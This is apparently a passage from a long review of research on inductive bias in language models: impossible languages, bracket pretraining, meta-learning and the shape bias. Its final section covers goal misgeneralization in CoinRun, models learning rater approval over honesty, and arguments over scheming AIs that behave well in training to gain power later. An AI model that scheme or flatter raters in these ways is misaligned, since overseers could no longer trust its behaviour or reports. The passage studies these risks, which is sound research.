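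Hunter (2025), in *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones*, raises a different problem with the counting languages. Linguists claim that people can learn rules that link distant words through phrase structure but not rules that link them by counting. Kallini and colleagues compared an ending four words after the verb with one right next to it, so the networks might find the distant ending harder to predict, whatever rule places it. Both languages also keep ordinary English questions and agreement, so they contain the same number of hierarchical rules.

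Hunter proposes comparing two languages in which the verb's ending can be far from the verb. In one, the ending follows the object, as in "He clean the bookshelf S with glee", and in the other it follows the fourth word after the verb, as in "He clean the bookshelf with glee S". A network with a human-like bias should learn the first more easily. The corpus would be hard to make, because linguists disagree about what counts as the object in phrases such as "look up the number". Kallini and Potts welcome the proposal and leave open which networks would show the preference. Until someone runs this comparison, the counting results provide little evidence about a bias towards phrase structure.

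### Tests in other languages

English might be an unusual case, so two teams repeated the comparison in other languages. *Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) used translations of the same sentences into 12 languages, with about 10 million words in the English version. In 11 of them, the real language had lower average perplexity than all its shuffled and reversed variants at every point measured. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighbouring tokens made the text very slightly easier to predict, but not significantly. In French, Italian and Portuguese, many of the differences became small or insignificant later in training.

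No perplexity threshold separated all the real languages from all the impossible ones. Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder for the networks than English shuffled in blocks of three. A simple classifier that used perplexity to sort languages into the two groups scored 0.75, where 1 is perfect. This is weaker evidence against a human-like bias than it seems, because a learner could find every real language easier than its own scrambled version and still find Russian harder than English.

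Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, tested GPT-2 on nine languages and six altered versions of each. GPT-2 did better on the real language in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what we would expect by chance (p = 0.892). Perplexity also varied more between languages than between a language and its altered versions. Ziv and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 does not share the biases that shape human languages.

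The six changes in this total gave different results. When neighbouring tokens swapped places throughout the sentence, the real language was easier to learn in eight of nine cases, much as in *Anything Goes?*. It was easier in only two of nine with full reversal, and in two of nine when only the first and third tokens swapped places. Full reversal keeps related words equally close together, and swapping two tokens leaves most of the sentence intact. A network sensitive mainly to the distance between related words would have little trouble with either.

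The two teams also trained their networks differently. Ziv and colleagues used about 90 million words of Wikipedia and their own way of dividing text into tokens, and they did not gradually raise the learning rate at the start. Their total computing time of about 81 hours, at an hour per run, suggests that they trained only one network on each of their 81 corpora. Many of their learning curves nearly coincided, so the random seed could have determined which language seemed easier to learn.

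Results for reversal vary widely across studies. Kallini and colleagues found a small disadvantage, but in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) a GPT-2 network ended with a loss of 1.81 on reversed English and 0.83 on natural English. That experiment also used a single run per condition. The evidence that networks learn more slowly is therefore fairly consistent for languages that scatter related words but unreliable for reversal.

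### Unusual but possible word orders

Yang, Aoyama and colleagues tested a word order that linguists have found in no language but that isn't obviously impossible. They rearranged only the words inside noun phrases, for example changing "the three fantastically interesting books" to "books three the fantastically interesting". The networks still had slightly lower perplexity on the rearranged text than on the real text in all four languages tested. This is probably because the rearranged text followed one strict order, while real languages allow exceptions such as "a beautiful five days".

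In a second test, which used minimal pairs, networks more reliably assigned higher probability to the order used in their training language when that language was real than when it had one of the two unattested orders. Perplexity had not shown this difference for the same networks.

*Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (2026) also compared learning speed with final performance, using altered versions of English and Japanese with unlikely word orders. The networks learned these versions more slowly but eventually did about as well on some measures. Bowers and Mitchell point out that errors in the altered text might explain part of the delay, a possibility also acknowledged in the study.

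A model's probabilities also reflect much more than grammar. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) compared the surprisal of sentences in eight models. In a sentence about being thirsty, replacing "cold water" with "cold laptops" raised surprisal more than replacing it with the ungrammatical "water cold". This matters less when two corpora contain the same words in different orders, but it makes perplexity a poor general test of whether something is possible in human language.

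### Larger models

In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the disadvantage persists in larger models. The table shows how much each change raised perplexity above the control.

| Change | GPT-2, about 0.1 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
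| Even-odd shuffle | 30.3% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Partial reversal | 9.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Ending four words late | 32.9% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on meaning and less on word order, so they can master impossible languages as long as the meaning is recoverable. But the larger models had already processed trillions of tokens before this training began. A model trained on English only has to learn how the English was rearranged, so it is more like Musso's adult participants than like a child.

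The random shuffle is also a reason for caution in comparing GPT-2 with Qwen. Its penalty fell by more than half from GPT-2 to Qwen, but no model can learn to predict a random order, so a better model should not reduce the penalty that much. Differences in how the two families process or score text probably account for some of the apparent improvement. Comparing the two Qwen models avoids much of this problem. Between them, the penalty for every learnable change fell by a fifth to a half, while the penalty for the random shuffle rose.

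### A preference for nearby words

Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 has a bias towards information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to be close together. Human languages generally have this property. The bias would explain why shuffling words within small blocks does less harm than shuffling a whole sentence. Someya and colleagues later supported the idea using invented languages that were equally unpredictable overall but differed in how well nearby symbols predicted the next one.

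McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, isolated distance more strictly. They built languages in which the last k symbols give no information about the next one:

I(W; Cₙ) = 0 for all n ≤ k.

W is the next symbol, Cₙ is the n symbols before it, and I is the mutual information, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Alternating two unrelated sequences, A₁A₂A₃ and B₁B₂B₃, as A₁B₁A₂B₂A₃B₃ makes such a language for k = 1. The symbol just before A₂ is now B₁, which comes from the other sequence and doesn't help predict A₂. In the control language, one sequence follows the other, so both languages contain the same symbols and the same total uncertainty.

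GPT-2 networks learned all the languages almost perfectly for every k from 1 to 8, with a final loss within 1% of the lowest possible value. But they took longer when the sequences alternated, and the delay generally grew with k. This is the clearest evidence that a network can be slow to learn an unnatural pattern and still master it. However, the languages had only six symbols, and the alternating sequences both crossed each other and stretched over longer distances.

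The cause of the delay is still uncertain. A transformer can use every earlier symbol at once, so it is not obvious why it would favour the nearest ones. McInnerney and colleagues found no such delay in DeBERTa, a model trained on masked prediction. They suggest that the bias comes from predicting text in order, although the two models also represent position differently.

### What the bias means for human language

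In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue that networks, though general learners, have inductive biases that align with the structure of language. In their reply to critics, they describe these biases as soft constraints, some specific to language and others useful for many tasks. On this view, the success of networks shows that the biases needed for language, innate or not, can be softer and broader than many linguists assumed.

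Bowers and Mitchell think the same experiments falsify networks as models of human language learning, because networks learn several impossible languages about as easily as English and need far more text than a child. They are not surprised that networks struggle with some other invented languages, since any learner that does well on some data must do badly on other data. Bolhuis and colleagues go further and argue that children cannot acquire patterns based on linear order, whereas networks readily detect them, so studying networks reveals nothing about how children learn.

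Futrell and Mahowald answer that a model can be informative even if it can learn impossible languages, and that people may be able to learn them too. They also object that every impossible variant in the 2024 experiments was harder to learn than its control, whereas Bowers and Mitchell describe only two as harder. Both descriptions have some basis, because the direction was consistent but the difference in perplexity was tiny for the counting languages.

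Bowers and Mitchell's argument refutes the claim that GPT-2 has all of a child's biases, but Futrell and Mahowald don't make that claim. Networks and people could still share a preference for nearby words. However, Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater (2026), in *When transformers learn "impossible" languages, what do they learn?*, observe that researchers have based claims of a human-like bias largely on how efficiently networks learn, and we can't tell from a slow learning curve alone why a network learned slowly.

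People prefer nearby words partly because memory fades. GPT-2's memory does not fade in this way, so the same preference may have a different cause in GPT-2. Kallini and Potts propose limiting networks' memory to see whether their preferences become more human-like. If they did, memory limits would be a plausible cause of the preference in both people and networks, but researchers would still need Hunter's comparison to tell whether networks share the human aversion to counting.

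## Can a network be given the biases it lacks?

If a network needs more text than a child because it lacks a certain bias, adding that bias should help it learn more from the same text. Researchers have tried to add biases by first training a network on artificial data, by training it on thousands of small invented languages, or by changing how it uses earlier words in a sentence.

### Brackets before English

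Researchers can train a network on artificial strings that share some property of human language before training it on real text. The strings contain no words, so the network can carry over only general ways of predicting.

The most common choice is a Dyck language, in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket. In "([])", the square pair opens and closes inside the round pair, much as "who is tall" sits inside "The man who is tall is happy". After reading "([", a network should learn that "]" can come next but ")" can't. A looser version lets pairs cross, as in "([)]". Crossing links also occur in human languages such as Swiss German, which can list several nouns and then their verbs in the same order.

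Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023), in *Injecting structural hints*, trained each GPT-2 network on a billion symbols of one artificial language and then on Wikipedia in English, Japanese or Basque. In all three languages, networks that started with crossing brackets reached the lowest perplexity, followed by those that started with nested brackets, repeated blocks of symbols and random symbols. The distances between matching brackets were similar in the crossing and nested strings, so distance does not explain the difference in perplexity. Replacing 1% of the nested brackets with crossing ones lowered perplexity by an average of 5 points.

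This is evidence against the idea that nesting alone is the most useful bias for language. But perplexity doesn't show which aspects of language the networks learned better. Crossing links occur in meaning and conversation as well as in grammar, so the improvement may have little to do with syntax.

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) measured how much real text such training can replace. They trained networks with 160 million weights briefly on other data, then on about 665 million tokens of web text. The table gives the results for each first phase at its best length.

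| First phase | Example | Loss on web text | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.780 | 71.0% |
| Other web text | – | 3.754 | 71.0% |
| Nested brackets, one type | ((())) | 3.760 | 71.7% |
| Nested brackets, 64 types | ([{}]) | 3.743 | 71.9% |
| Crossing brackets, 64 types | ([{])} | 3.741 | 71.8% |
| Copied strings | 123123 | 3.792 | 71.4% |
| Random numbers | – | 3.798 | 71.2% |

Crossing brackets worked best with only 500 updates, or about 33 million symbols. Longer training on brackets eventually made the networks worse at English.

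In a larger test, a network with a billion weights needed 1.10 billion tokens, including the brackets, to reach the loss that an ordinary network reached after 1.63 billion, which is 33% fewer. Even the smaller total is about ten times the size of the largest child-scale corpora.

The smaller networks also give a reason to doubt that the brackets produced all of the saving. By Hu and colleagues' measure, each update on crossing brackets replaced 7.15 updates on web text, for a total saving of about 31%. Each update on other web text in the first phase replaced 6.65, for a saving of about 28%. One update on web text should not replace more than six others. It probably did so because the learning rate rose gradually from zero in both phases, so adding a phase changed the training schedule as well as the data.

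### Why brackets might help

Hu and colleagues expected the best artificial language to contain the kinds of links found in human language and be easy for a transformer to learn. Crossing brackets meet both conditions. A network can check them by keeping a separate count of open brackets for each type and checking that no count falls below zero and that every count ends at zero. Nested brackets of several types are harder because the network also has to track the order in which they opened.

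To find out what carried over from brackets to English, Hu and colleagues identified the half of the network's attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. They then trained the whole network on English and switched off the other half. The remaining heads predicted English better, and scored higher on grammar, than randomly chosen halves. The network therefore kept using the heads it had developed for brackets, although it did better with all its heads.

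Hu and colleagues also made imitation strings with the same frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples as the crossing brackets, but without the matching rule. These helped less than the real strings, so the rule contributed to the benefit. However, a network can follow this rule by counting, without representing phrases. The networks may have learned to connect distant symbols rather than to prefer hierarchical rules.

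The effect on grammar was small. The BLiMP score rose by 0.8 points with crossing brackets, less than the margin of error for the networks without a first phase, and scores on some kinds of grammar fell. The evidence that brackets speed up prediction is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improve a network's grammar.

### Practising on 25,000 languages

Meta-learning trains a network to learn new tasks well, rather than to perform one particular task. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2025) used it to transfer the inductive biases of a Bayesian model to an LSTM.

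McCoy and Griffiths's Bayesian model defines a prior over invented languages, each built from a few operations such as joining symbols, choosing between them or repeating them. For example, "A, then one or more Cs, then F or B" gives strings such as ACF and ACCB. Another operation inserts new copies of AB inside the old ones, which gives AABB and AAABBB. The prior favors languages with short descriptions, so which languages count as simple depends on the operations McCoy and Griffiths chose.

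They sampled 25,000 languages from this prior and repeated the following steps for each one:

1. Copy the network's starting weights.
2. Train the copy on 10 to 200 strings from the language.
3. Test the trained copy on new strings from the same language.
4. Adjust the original starting weights so that a copy trained in the same way would make fewer errors.

In its basic form, the adjustment is

Mᵢ₊₁ = Mᵢ − γ∇L(M′ᵢ).

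Mᵢ is the set of starting weights before language i, M′ᵢ is the trained copy, L is that copy's loss on the new strings and γ is the step size. The gradient ∇ measures how that loss would change if the starting weights changed. The procedure is designed to find weights that will predict well after a little training on a new language, rather than weights that already predict well, as in ordinary training.

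McCoy and Griffiths then tested the network on 56 invented languages that it had not practised on. An LSTM with random starting weights needed about ten times as many examples as a Bayesian learner to reach the same score, while the practised LSTM needed about as many as the Bayesian learner. The practised LSTM took at most five minutes per language, and the Bayesian learner took between one minute and seven days.

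The training method mattered as well as the data. When McCoy and Griffiths combined the 25,000 languages into a single corpus and trained a network to predict it in the ordinary way, the results were substantially worse than with meta-learning. Meta-learning also worked less well for transformers than for LSTMs, so it may be harder to apply to current language models.

### From invented languages to child-directed speech

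The Bayesian learner was too slow to train on a large corpus, but the practised LSTM could learn from the same 8.6 million words of child-directed speech that Yedetore and colleagues used. Its practice languages used only ten symbols, so McCoy and Griffiths replaced the layers that represent individual words and kept the rest of the starting weights.

The practised network reached a perplexity of 19.66, compared with 19.75 for an LSTM with random starting weights and 24.4 for a 5-gram model. The improvement over the ordinary LSTM was statistically significant but less than 0.01 bits per word. Since a bias matters more when data are scarce, McCoy and Griffiths also trained networks on smaller parts of the corpus, down to one sixty-fourth, or about 134,000 words. Practice often helped substantially and never did much harm. It helped most in small networks trained on little text and large networks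 trained on a lot, so it was not simply a substitute for data.

Practice raised average accuracy on four collections of minimal pairs by about a third of a point to just over one point. On two of them, much of the gain came from sentences with repeated phrases. For example, a network should give "is blue" a higher probability after "The book on the chair in the room" than after "The book was on the chair in the room". When these sentences were excluded, the practised network scored 73.1% on one collection and the ordinary network scored 73.3%. On the other, the practised network scored 71.8% and the ordinary network 71.3%.

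This pattern makes sense, because one of the operations in the practice languages was repetition. When McCoy and Griffiths removed that operation from the prior, the resulting networks did worse on invented languages that required it and, on average, on repeated phrases in English. Practised networks also responded more strongly when a sentence followed an identical one. McCoy and Griffiths had expected this because another operation keeps two parts of a string matched, but the effect remained when they removed that operation. They conclude that the method reliably transfers the intended bias to languages like those in the practice set, but that its effects on natural language are harder to predict.

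Two published comments dispute what the study achieved. Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, object that the method provides favourable starting weights rather than a prior. A Bayesian learner looks for the hypothesis that minimizes

−log P(D|h) − log P(h),

so the prior P(h) counts against complicated hypotheses throughout learning. The network minimizes only its prediction errors, which correspond to the first term. Well and colleagues also report that it overfits, fitting its training examples too closely and generalizing poorly to new data, unlike a real Bayesian learner.

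Starting weights still count as an inductive bias, because they affect which generalization the network reaches. The objection about overfitting is more serious, since a good prior is supposed to prevent it. That objection also suggests why learning an invented language from a few strings might not carry over to a child's much longer task. The other comment, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, accepts that such a network could model a child with something like universal grammar if it learned English rapidly, but argues that the simulations do not show such rapid learning. The tiny improvement on the full corpus supports that criticism.

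### Attention that follows a tree

Another way to add a bias is to change the network's calculations. At each word, a transformer's attention heads distribute weight over the current and earlier words, and words with more weight have more influence on the prediction. In ordinary training, the network must learn a useful distribution without guidance.

Yoshida and colleagues' Tree-Planted Transformer, introduced in 2024, uses parse trees to guide attention during training. Yang and colleagues used a version based on dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. In "The man who is tall is happy", "tall" comes right before the second "is", while "man" is four words away. In the tree, however, "man" is one link from that "is" and "tall" is three. Training encourages the network to give more attention to words that are closer in the tree. If the target weight halved with each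 link, for instance, "man" would get four times as much weight as "tall".

This bias is much stronger than the one brackets provide. But it relies on parses from a separate program, like McCoy and colleagues' tree network and unlike DuSell and Cotterell's stack-augmented networks. If tree-guided attention helps, that shows attention to structure is useful, but it doesn't explain how a child could come to have it.

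### Memory that grows during training

A bias can also come from a limitation. In 1990, the psychologist Elissa Newport proposed that young children learn grammar well partly because they can't hold much in memory. According to this "less is more" hypothesis, limited memory filters out complicated material and focuses children's attention on nearby words.

Mita and colleagues simulated this idea in 2025 with a penalty on distant words that fades during training. Yang and colleagues give the attention weights for word i as

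softmax(qᵢKᵀ + rᵗbᵢ), where bᵢ = [−(i − 1), …, −1, 0].

The term qᵢKᵀ contains the ordinary attention scores, and softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The penalty bᵢ is 0 for the current word, −1 for the word before it, and so on. The number r is between 0 and 1, and t is the number of passes through the corpus, so rᵗ shrinks during training.

Yang and colleagues set r to 0.6. For a word ten positions back, the penalty is 10 at t = 0, which divides the word's weight relative to the current word by about 22,000. The penalty falls to about 0.78 at t = 5, which roughly halves the relative weight, and to 0.1 at t = 9, which lowers it by 10%. So the network starts with almost no access to distant words and ends with nearly normal access.

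A limited memory would affect any sequence, so this bias is not specific to language. Giving it to a network comes close to the experiment that Kallini and Potts suggested, although the network's memory grows over ten passes through the same text, which is not how a child's memory grows.

### Better general grammar, uneven gains on the disputed rules

Yang and colleagues tested crossing brackets, tree-guided attention and the fading penalty on POSH-BENCH, their set of minimal pairs for four disputed areas of grammar. For each bias, they trained three small GPT-2 networks for ten passes through the version of their 10-million-word corpus that excluded direct evidence. They also tried combining the brackets with the fading penalty.

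On broad grammar tests, including BLiMP and Zorro, tree-guided attention consistently scored best, followed by the networks with the fading penalty. On POSH-BENCH, the differences were smaller and less consistent. Tree-guided attention had a slight overall advantage there, mostly because it helped with question formation. It also helped with binding, the rules for words such as "herself", on POSH-BENCH and the other tests. It didn't help with islands, but combining brackets with the fading penalty did.

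The results for islands are surprising because trees should help a network connect distant words, and earlier work had found that the Tree-Planted Transformer improved on long-distance links. But to learn an island, a network has to learn that a link is not allowed, and a bias that makes distant words easier to connect does not by itself provide that restriction.

The differences in scores may reflect the training settings as well as the biases. Yang and colleagues trained the tree-guided network on separate sentences but gave the other networks longer stretches of text, which they limited to 32 tokens for the fading penalty, following Mita and colleagues. The bracket phase also lasted 2,000 updates, or about 33 million symbols at the study's usual batch size, which is more than three times the number of words in the corpus. Hu and colleagues used about the same number of brackets before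 a much larger amount of text. With such a small corpus, a different proportion of brackets to text might work better.

Still, the experiment shows that a higher score on broad grammar tests is a poor guide to whether a network has the bias it needs for a particular rule. A bias that speeds up ordinary learning can raise the average score on common grammar, but learning a rule with little or no direct evidence depends much more on whether the bias favours the right generalization.

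### Learning to prefer shape

Researchers choose the bias in all these methods, whereas children may learn some of theirs. Two- and three-year-olds who hear a new noun for an object usually apply it to other objects of the same shape, rather than to ones of the same size or texture. This shape bias helps them learn names from very few examples.

In 2002, Smith and colleagues tested whether experience could produce a shape bias. Over eight weeks, they taught 17-month-olds names for categories of objects, with the objects in each category sharing a shape. The children then began to prefer shape when they learned names for new objects. They had learned a general principle about nouns as well as the particular names. Psychologists call such a principle an overhypothesis because it guides the choice among more specific hypotheses.

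Kemp and colleagues described this kind of learning mathematically in 2007. Their Bayesian model infers a number, α, that is small when each category has mostly one shape. If there are ten shapes and all are equally common overall, then after one example of a new category the probability that the next example has the same shape is

(1 + α/10) / (1 + α).

This is 99.6% when α = 0.005 but only 61% when α = 0.78. The learner estimates α from familiar categories, so it can learn what to expect of a new noun from the names for balls and cups.

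*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, April 2026) tested whether transformers learn this principle by predicting text. The training sentences had the form "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing." "Blicket" always occurred with the shape word "mundi", while the words for colour and texture varied. Each corpus had 32 such nouns. An ideal Bayesian learner inferred an α of 0.005 from the text, so the text contained evidence for the principle.

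The networks had between 3.4 million and 25.6 million weights. In 120 runs across eight versions of the corpus, they always preferred the correct shape word to a wrong one for nouns they had seen. For new nouns, they chose the assigned shape about half the time, as expected from guessing. Cacioli concludes that networks that learn this way memorize examples without learning the general principle.

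The result for new nouns doesn't support that conclusion on its own. In the main test, the network had no information about which shape went with the new noun, so even a child with a perfect shape bias would have had to guess. Cacioli's more informative test gave the network one example first, such as "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing." The correct shape word's average rank then improved from 5.65 to 4.28. But it improved almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun from the one in the example. The network had learned to predict a shape word it had just seen, without connecting that word to "zull".

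Even this failure may have a cause other than a missing shape bias. The network's representations of the new nouns had never been trained, so it treated the nouns as almost identical, whereas a child can usually hear that two unfamiliar words differ. When Cacioli replaced those representations with the ones for familiar nouns, the network could tell the new nouns apart again.

The training text also apparently encouraged the networks to rely on sentence patterns. In one version, some nouns had a fixed texture instead of a fixed shape. The networks chose the correct texture word 98% to 100% of the time when the sentence had its familiar form, but only 14% to 24% of the time when they saw the noun without it. Cacioli notes that more varied sentences might have reduced this reliance, which would fit Qin and colleagues' finding that networks memorize when the training text has few sentence structures.

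Other networks have learned similar biases from data. Cacioli describes earlier models by Samuelson and by Colunga and Smith in which something like a shape bias emerged from associations between names and features. In 2023, Lake and Baroni used meta-learning to train transformers on many small grammars, and the networks developed several human-like preferences, including the tendency to assume that a new word refers to something that does not yet have a name. Whether a network acquires useful biases like these depends on how varied the data are and on whether training rewards learning something new.

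### One missing bias or several?

None of the biases that Yang and colleagues tried helped with all the disputed rules. If a single missing bias explained the gap between children and networks, adding it should help with all of them. The researchers suggest that good generalization may require several biases together, and ask whether children too rely on different biases for different rules or have a single, more unified mechanism. They acknowledge that other ways of building in the same biases might give different results, so a single bias could still explain the gap if nobody has yet implemented it well.

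The reductions in text are also too small. Hu and colleagues cut the amount of text needed by a third, which would shrink a data gap of 30,000 to 1 to about 20,000 to 1. Closing the gap would take about 26 independent reductions of that size. Much of the gap reflects knowledge that children don't have, so a fair target would be to close only part of it. But on question formation, Yang and colleagues' transformers did no better with 100 million words than with 10 million. A bias that only helped the network learn more from each word would not help there, so the network needs one that changes which rule it learns.

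One version of the single-bias idea remains plausible, in which children start with a general ability to learn overhypotheses and use it to acquire many specific biases, including the shape bias. This would fit the acceleration that Frank found in children's word learning, which a fixed head start does not explain. Meta-learning can give a network this ability, at least for simple languages. But McCoy and Griffiths needed 25,000 languages to do so, while most children hear only one or two. A child would have to be born with the ability or develop it by treating each new noun or type of sentence as a separate task to practise on.

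## Why would inductive bias decide how values generalize?

After pretraining, developers teach a language model how to behave mainly by showing it good answers and rewarding the ones that raters prefer. These examples fit more than one value, much as simple questions fit more than one rule for moving auxiliaries. A value here means a rule that describes what the model tends to choose, whether or not the model feels anything. A model that gives a thousand true answers may have learned to be honest, to say what raters approve of, or to repeat what most people believe. These three values lead to different answers only when the truth is unwelcome or unfamiliar. If training includes no such cases, the model's inductive bias determines how it answers in them.

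### An illustration: honesty or approval

Suppose a model trains on 10,000 questions. The rules "be honest" and "say what the rater approves of" lead to the same answer on 9,980 of them. On the other 20 (0.2%), the rater prefers a false answer, such as praise for a weak essay.

If developers leave out those 20 cases, both rules fit the training data perfectly, and the learner's prior preference determines which one it learns. If developers include the cases and raters score them as usual, the approved answer earns the reward every time, so the evidence favors the rule of giving approved answers. A child learning grammar gets better evidence, because the rare questions that distinguish the linear rule from the hierarchical one support the rule adults follow. Developers can make these cases favor the true answers by having someone check the facts and reward those answers instead.

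Bias can still matter when the 20 cases are included, because a learner can treat them as exceptions. "Be honest, except in these 20 cases" fits the uncorrected ratings perfectly. There are about 2²⁰⁵ ways to choose 20 cases out of 10,000, so listing the exceptions takes about 205 bits. Suppose the learner picks the rule with the shortest full description. It will adopt honesty with 20 exceptions if describing what the rater approves of takes 300 bits more than describing honesty, but it will adopt approval if the difference is only 100 bits.

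Both learners would have perfect training scores but give opposite answers to new questions of this kind. If the truth is unwelcome in 5% of conversations after release, the learner that adopted the approval rule will give false answers in 5% of them. That is 25 times the share of training cases in which the two rules disagreed.

### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave an early demonstration of this problem, using a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

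Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its developers intended. "Go right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward on every training level. Langosco and colleagues argue that the outcome in such cases depends mostly on whether the inductive biases of the network and its training algorithm favour a substitute goal. They expect a substitute to have an advantage if it is simpler than the intended goal or gives the agent more frequent feedback.

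In a second experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, even though its rewards had not favoured colour over shape.

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more random levels reduced it further. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level. Their agent also went for coins in the other 80%, where it had never seen one. More variety was needed in another maze, where Langosco and colleagues placed a piece of cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner. The agent kept using the corner as its guide until the region was quite large.

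The learning algorithm can matter too. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels collected 59% of the moved coins. That is only slightly more than the 55.5% a baseline agent collected, and better skill at avoiding lava and monsters could explain the difference. Another agent, with a different algorithm, trained on the same levels and then kept learning on the test levels without reward information. It turned back for a coin where the standard agent got stuck. But this agent had more data as well as a different algorithm, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of bias.

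Even a single agent may not have one consistent goal. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was next to the wall at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 trials. Apparently, the actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to value the wall.

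### Do children's moral rules go beyond what adults teach?

Some philosophers and psychologists have made a poverty-of-the-stimulus argument about morality. In *Mind Your Morals*, Dwyer (2008) argues that children everywhere learn to judge actions as permissible or forbidden, with or without much explicit moral instruction. Dwyer suggests that a universal moral grammar limits which moral systems a child can acquire, and that the child's surroundings influence which of these the child does acquire. The claim is about the ability to judge actions, not about whether people behave well.

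Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke (1998), in *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar*, asked 125 adults whether various actions were permissible. Most people agreed on the judgments but justified them very differently, and they could not state the principles that seemed to guide them. Mikhail and colleagues explain the judgments with "act trees", which represent an action at several levels, such as throwing a switch, thereby diverting a trolley and thereby killing a bystander. Adults who cannot state the principles presumably do not teach them explicitly, and Mikhail and colleagues propose that the principles develop from an innate faculty.

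However, a child can learn a principle from examples without anyone stating it. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, by Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, uses the size principle to explain moral distinctions. The same principle lets a learner prefer a narrower grammar. Suppose a child sees an adult scold someone for dropping litter. The rule might be "don't drop litter" or "don't leave litter on the ground", which also forbids walking past it. If the wider rule forbids twice as many things, each example of someone scolded for dropping litter doubles the odds in favour of the narrow rule. After five such examples, and none of someone scolded for walking past litter, the odds have grown 32-fold. May's review of Nichols's book *Rational Rules* describes this kind of learning as unconscious but rational.

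People may not need five examples, though. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that participants in the earlier research inferred from a single violation that a rule forbade causing an outcome but not allowing it. If one example only doubles the odds, the participants probably already preferred such rules. Ayars and Nichols suggest that this preference is a learned overhypothesis. Because most of the rules people know forbid acts, they expect a new rule to do the same, much as children learn to expect a new noun to name objects of the same shape. The preference could also be innate.

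As in the dispute over grammar, both sides accept that learners need some bias but disagree about whether it is specific to the domain being learned. The moral argument has weaker evidence about what children are exposed to, because Dwyer doesn't count moral examples the way linguists have counted questions in speech to children.

The size principle can also lead to rules that many adults would reject. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir show that it can explain how people learn parochial rules, which apply only to some groups, without assuming an innate tribal bias. A language model that learned the same way from examples of honesty towards customers might infer a rule that requires honesty only towards customers.

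### Simple goals and numerous goals

AI risk researchers disagree about which goals training favours. Much of the debate concerns scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training to gain power later. Hubinger (2022) points out in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that a schemer and a model with the intended goal could behave identically throughout training. If so, only inductive bias can determine which one developers get.

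Hubinger argues that a preference for simplicity favours a schemer over a model with the intended goal. Suppose a model consists of knowledge about the world, a planning procedure and a goal. Both models need the same knowledge and a similar procedure. The intended goal has to specify what the developers want, which may be complicated. A schemer can have any simple long-term goal, because behaving well during training helps it pursue that goal later. It needs extra reasoning to work this out, so a preference for fast computation would count against it. But Hubinger expects developers to favour simplicity over speed because simpler solutions generalize better.

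Another argument is based on the number of possible goals. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes a counting argument as the claim that if a set contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect to draw an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. In *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), the Xs are schemers. Many long-term goals could motivate a model to scheme, but only a few specific goals would make a non-schemer do well in training.

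Carlsmith doubts the strict form of the argument, which treats every model as equally likely. Even if schemers outnumbered other models by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, 100 training steps could offset that if each step halved the ratio. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which the many possible routes to scheming make it a serious possibility but don't determine how likely it is. Overall, Carlsmith estimates about a 25% chance of scheming for a goal-directed AI that is somewhat above human level, understands its own situation and is trained with standard methods.

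Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, respond by applying the same reasoning to arithmetic. A network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all the training problems is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992).

Nearly all these functions give wrong answers to new problems. If training were equally likely to produce each one, the network would almost certainly get new problems wrong, but real networks learn to add. Failure is possible, because researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't learn anything about what training selects by counting functions, and put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1%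 or less.

Their example refutes a count that treats all functions as equally likely, but not one that takes simplicity into account. A reply posted below the essay argues that such a count is equivalent to a preference for simplicity. Suppose a program has N bits and a goal takes k of them to specify. The remaining bits can have any values, so the number of programs with that goal is

2^(N − k).

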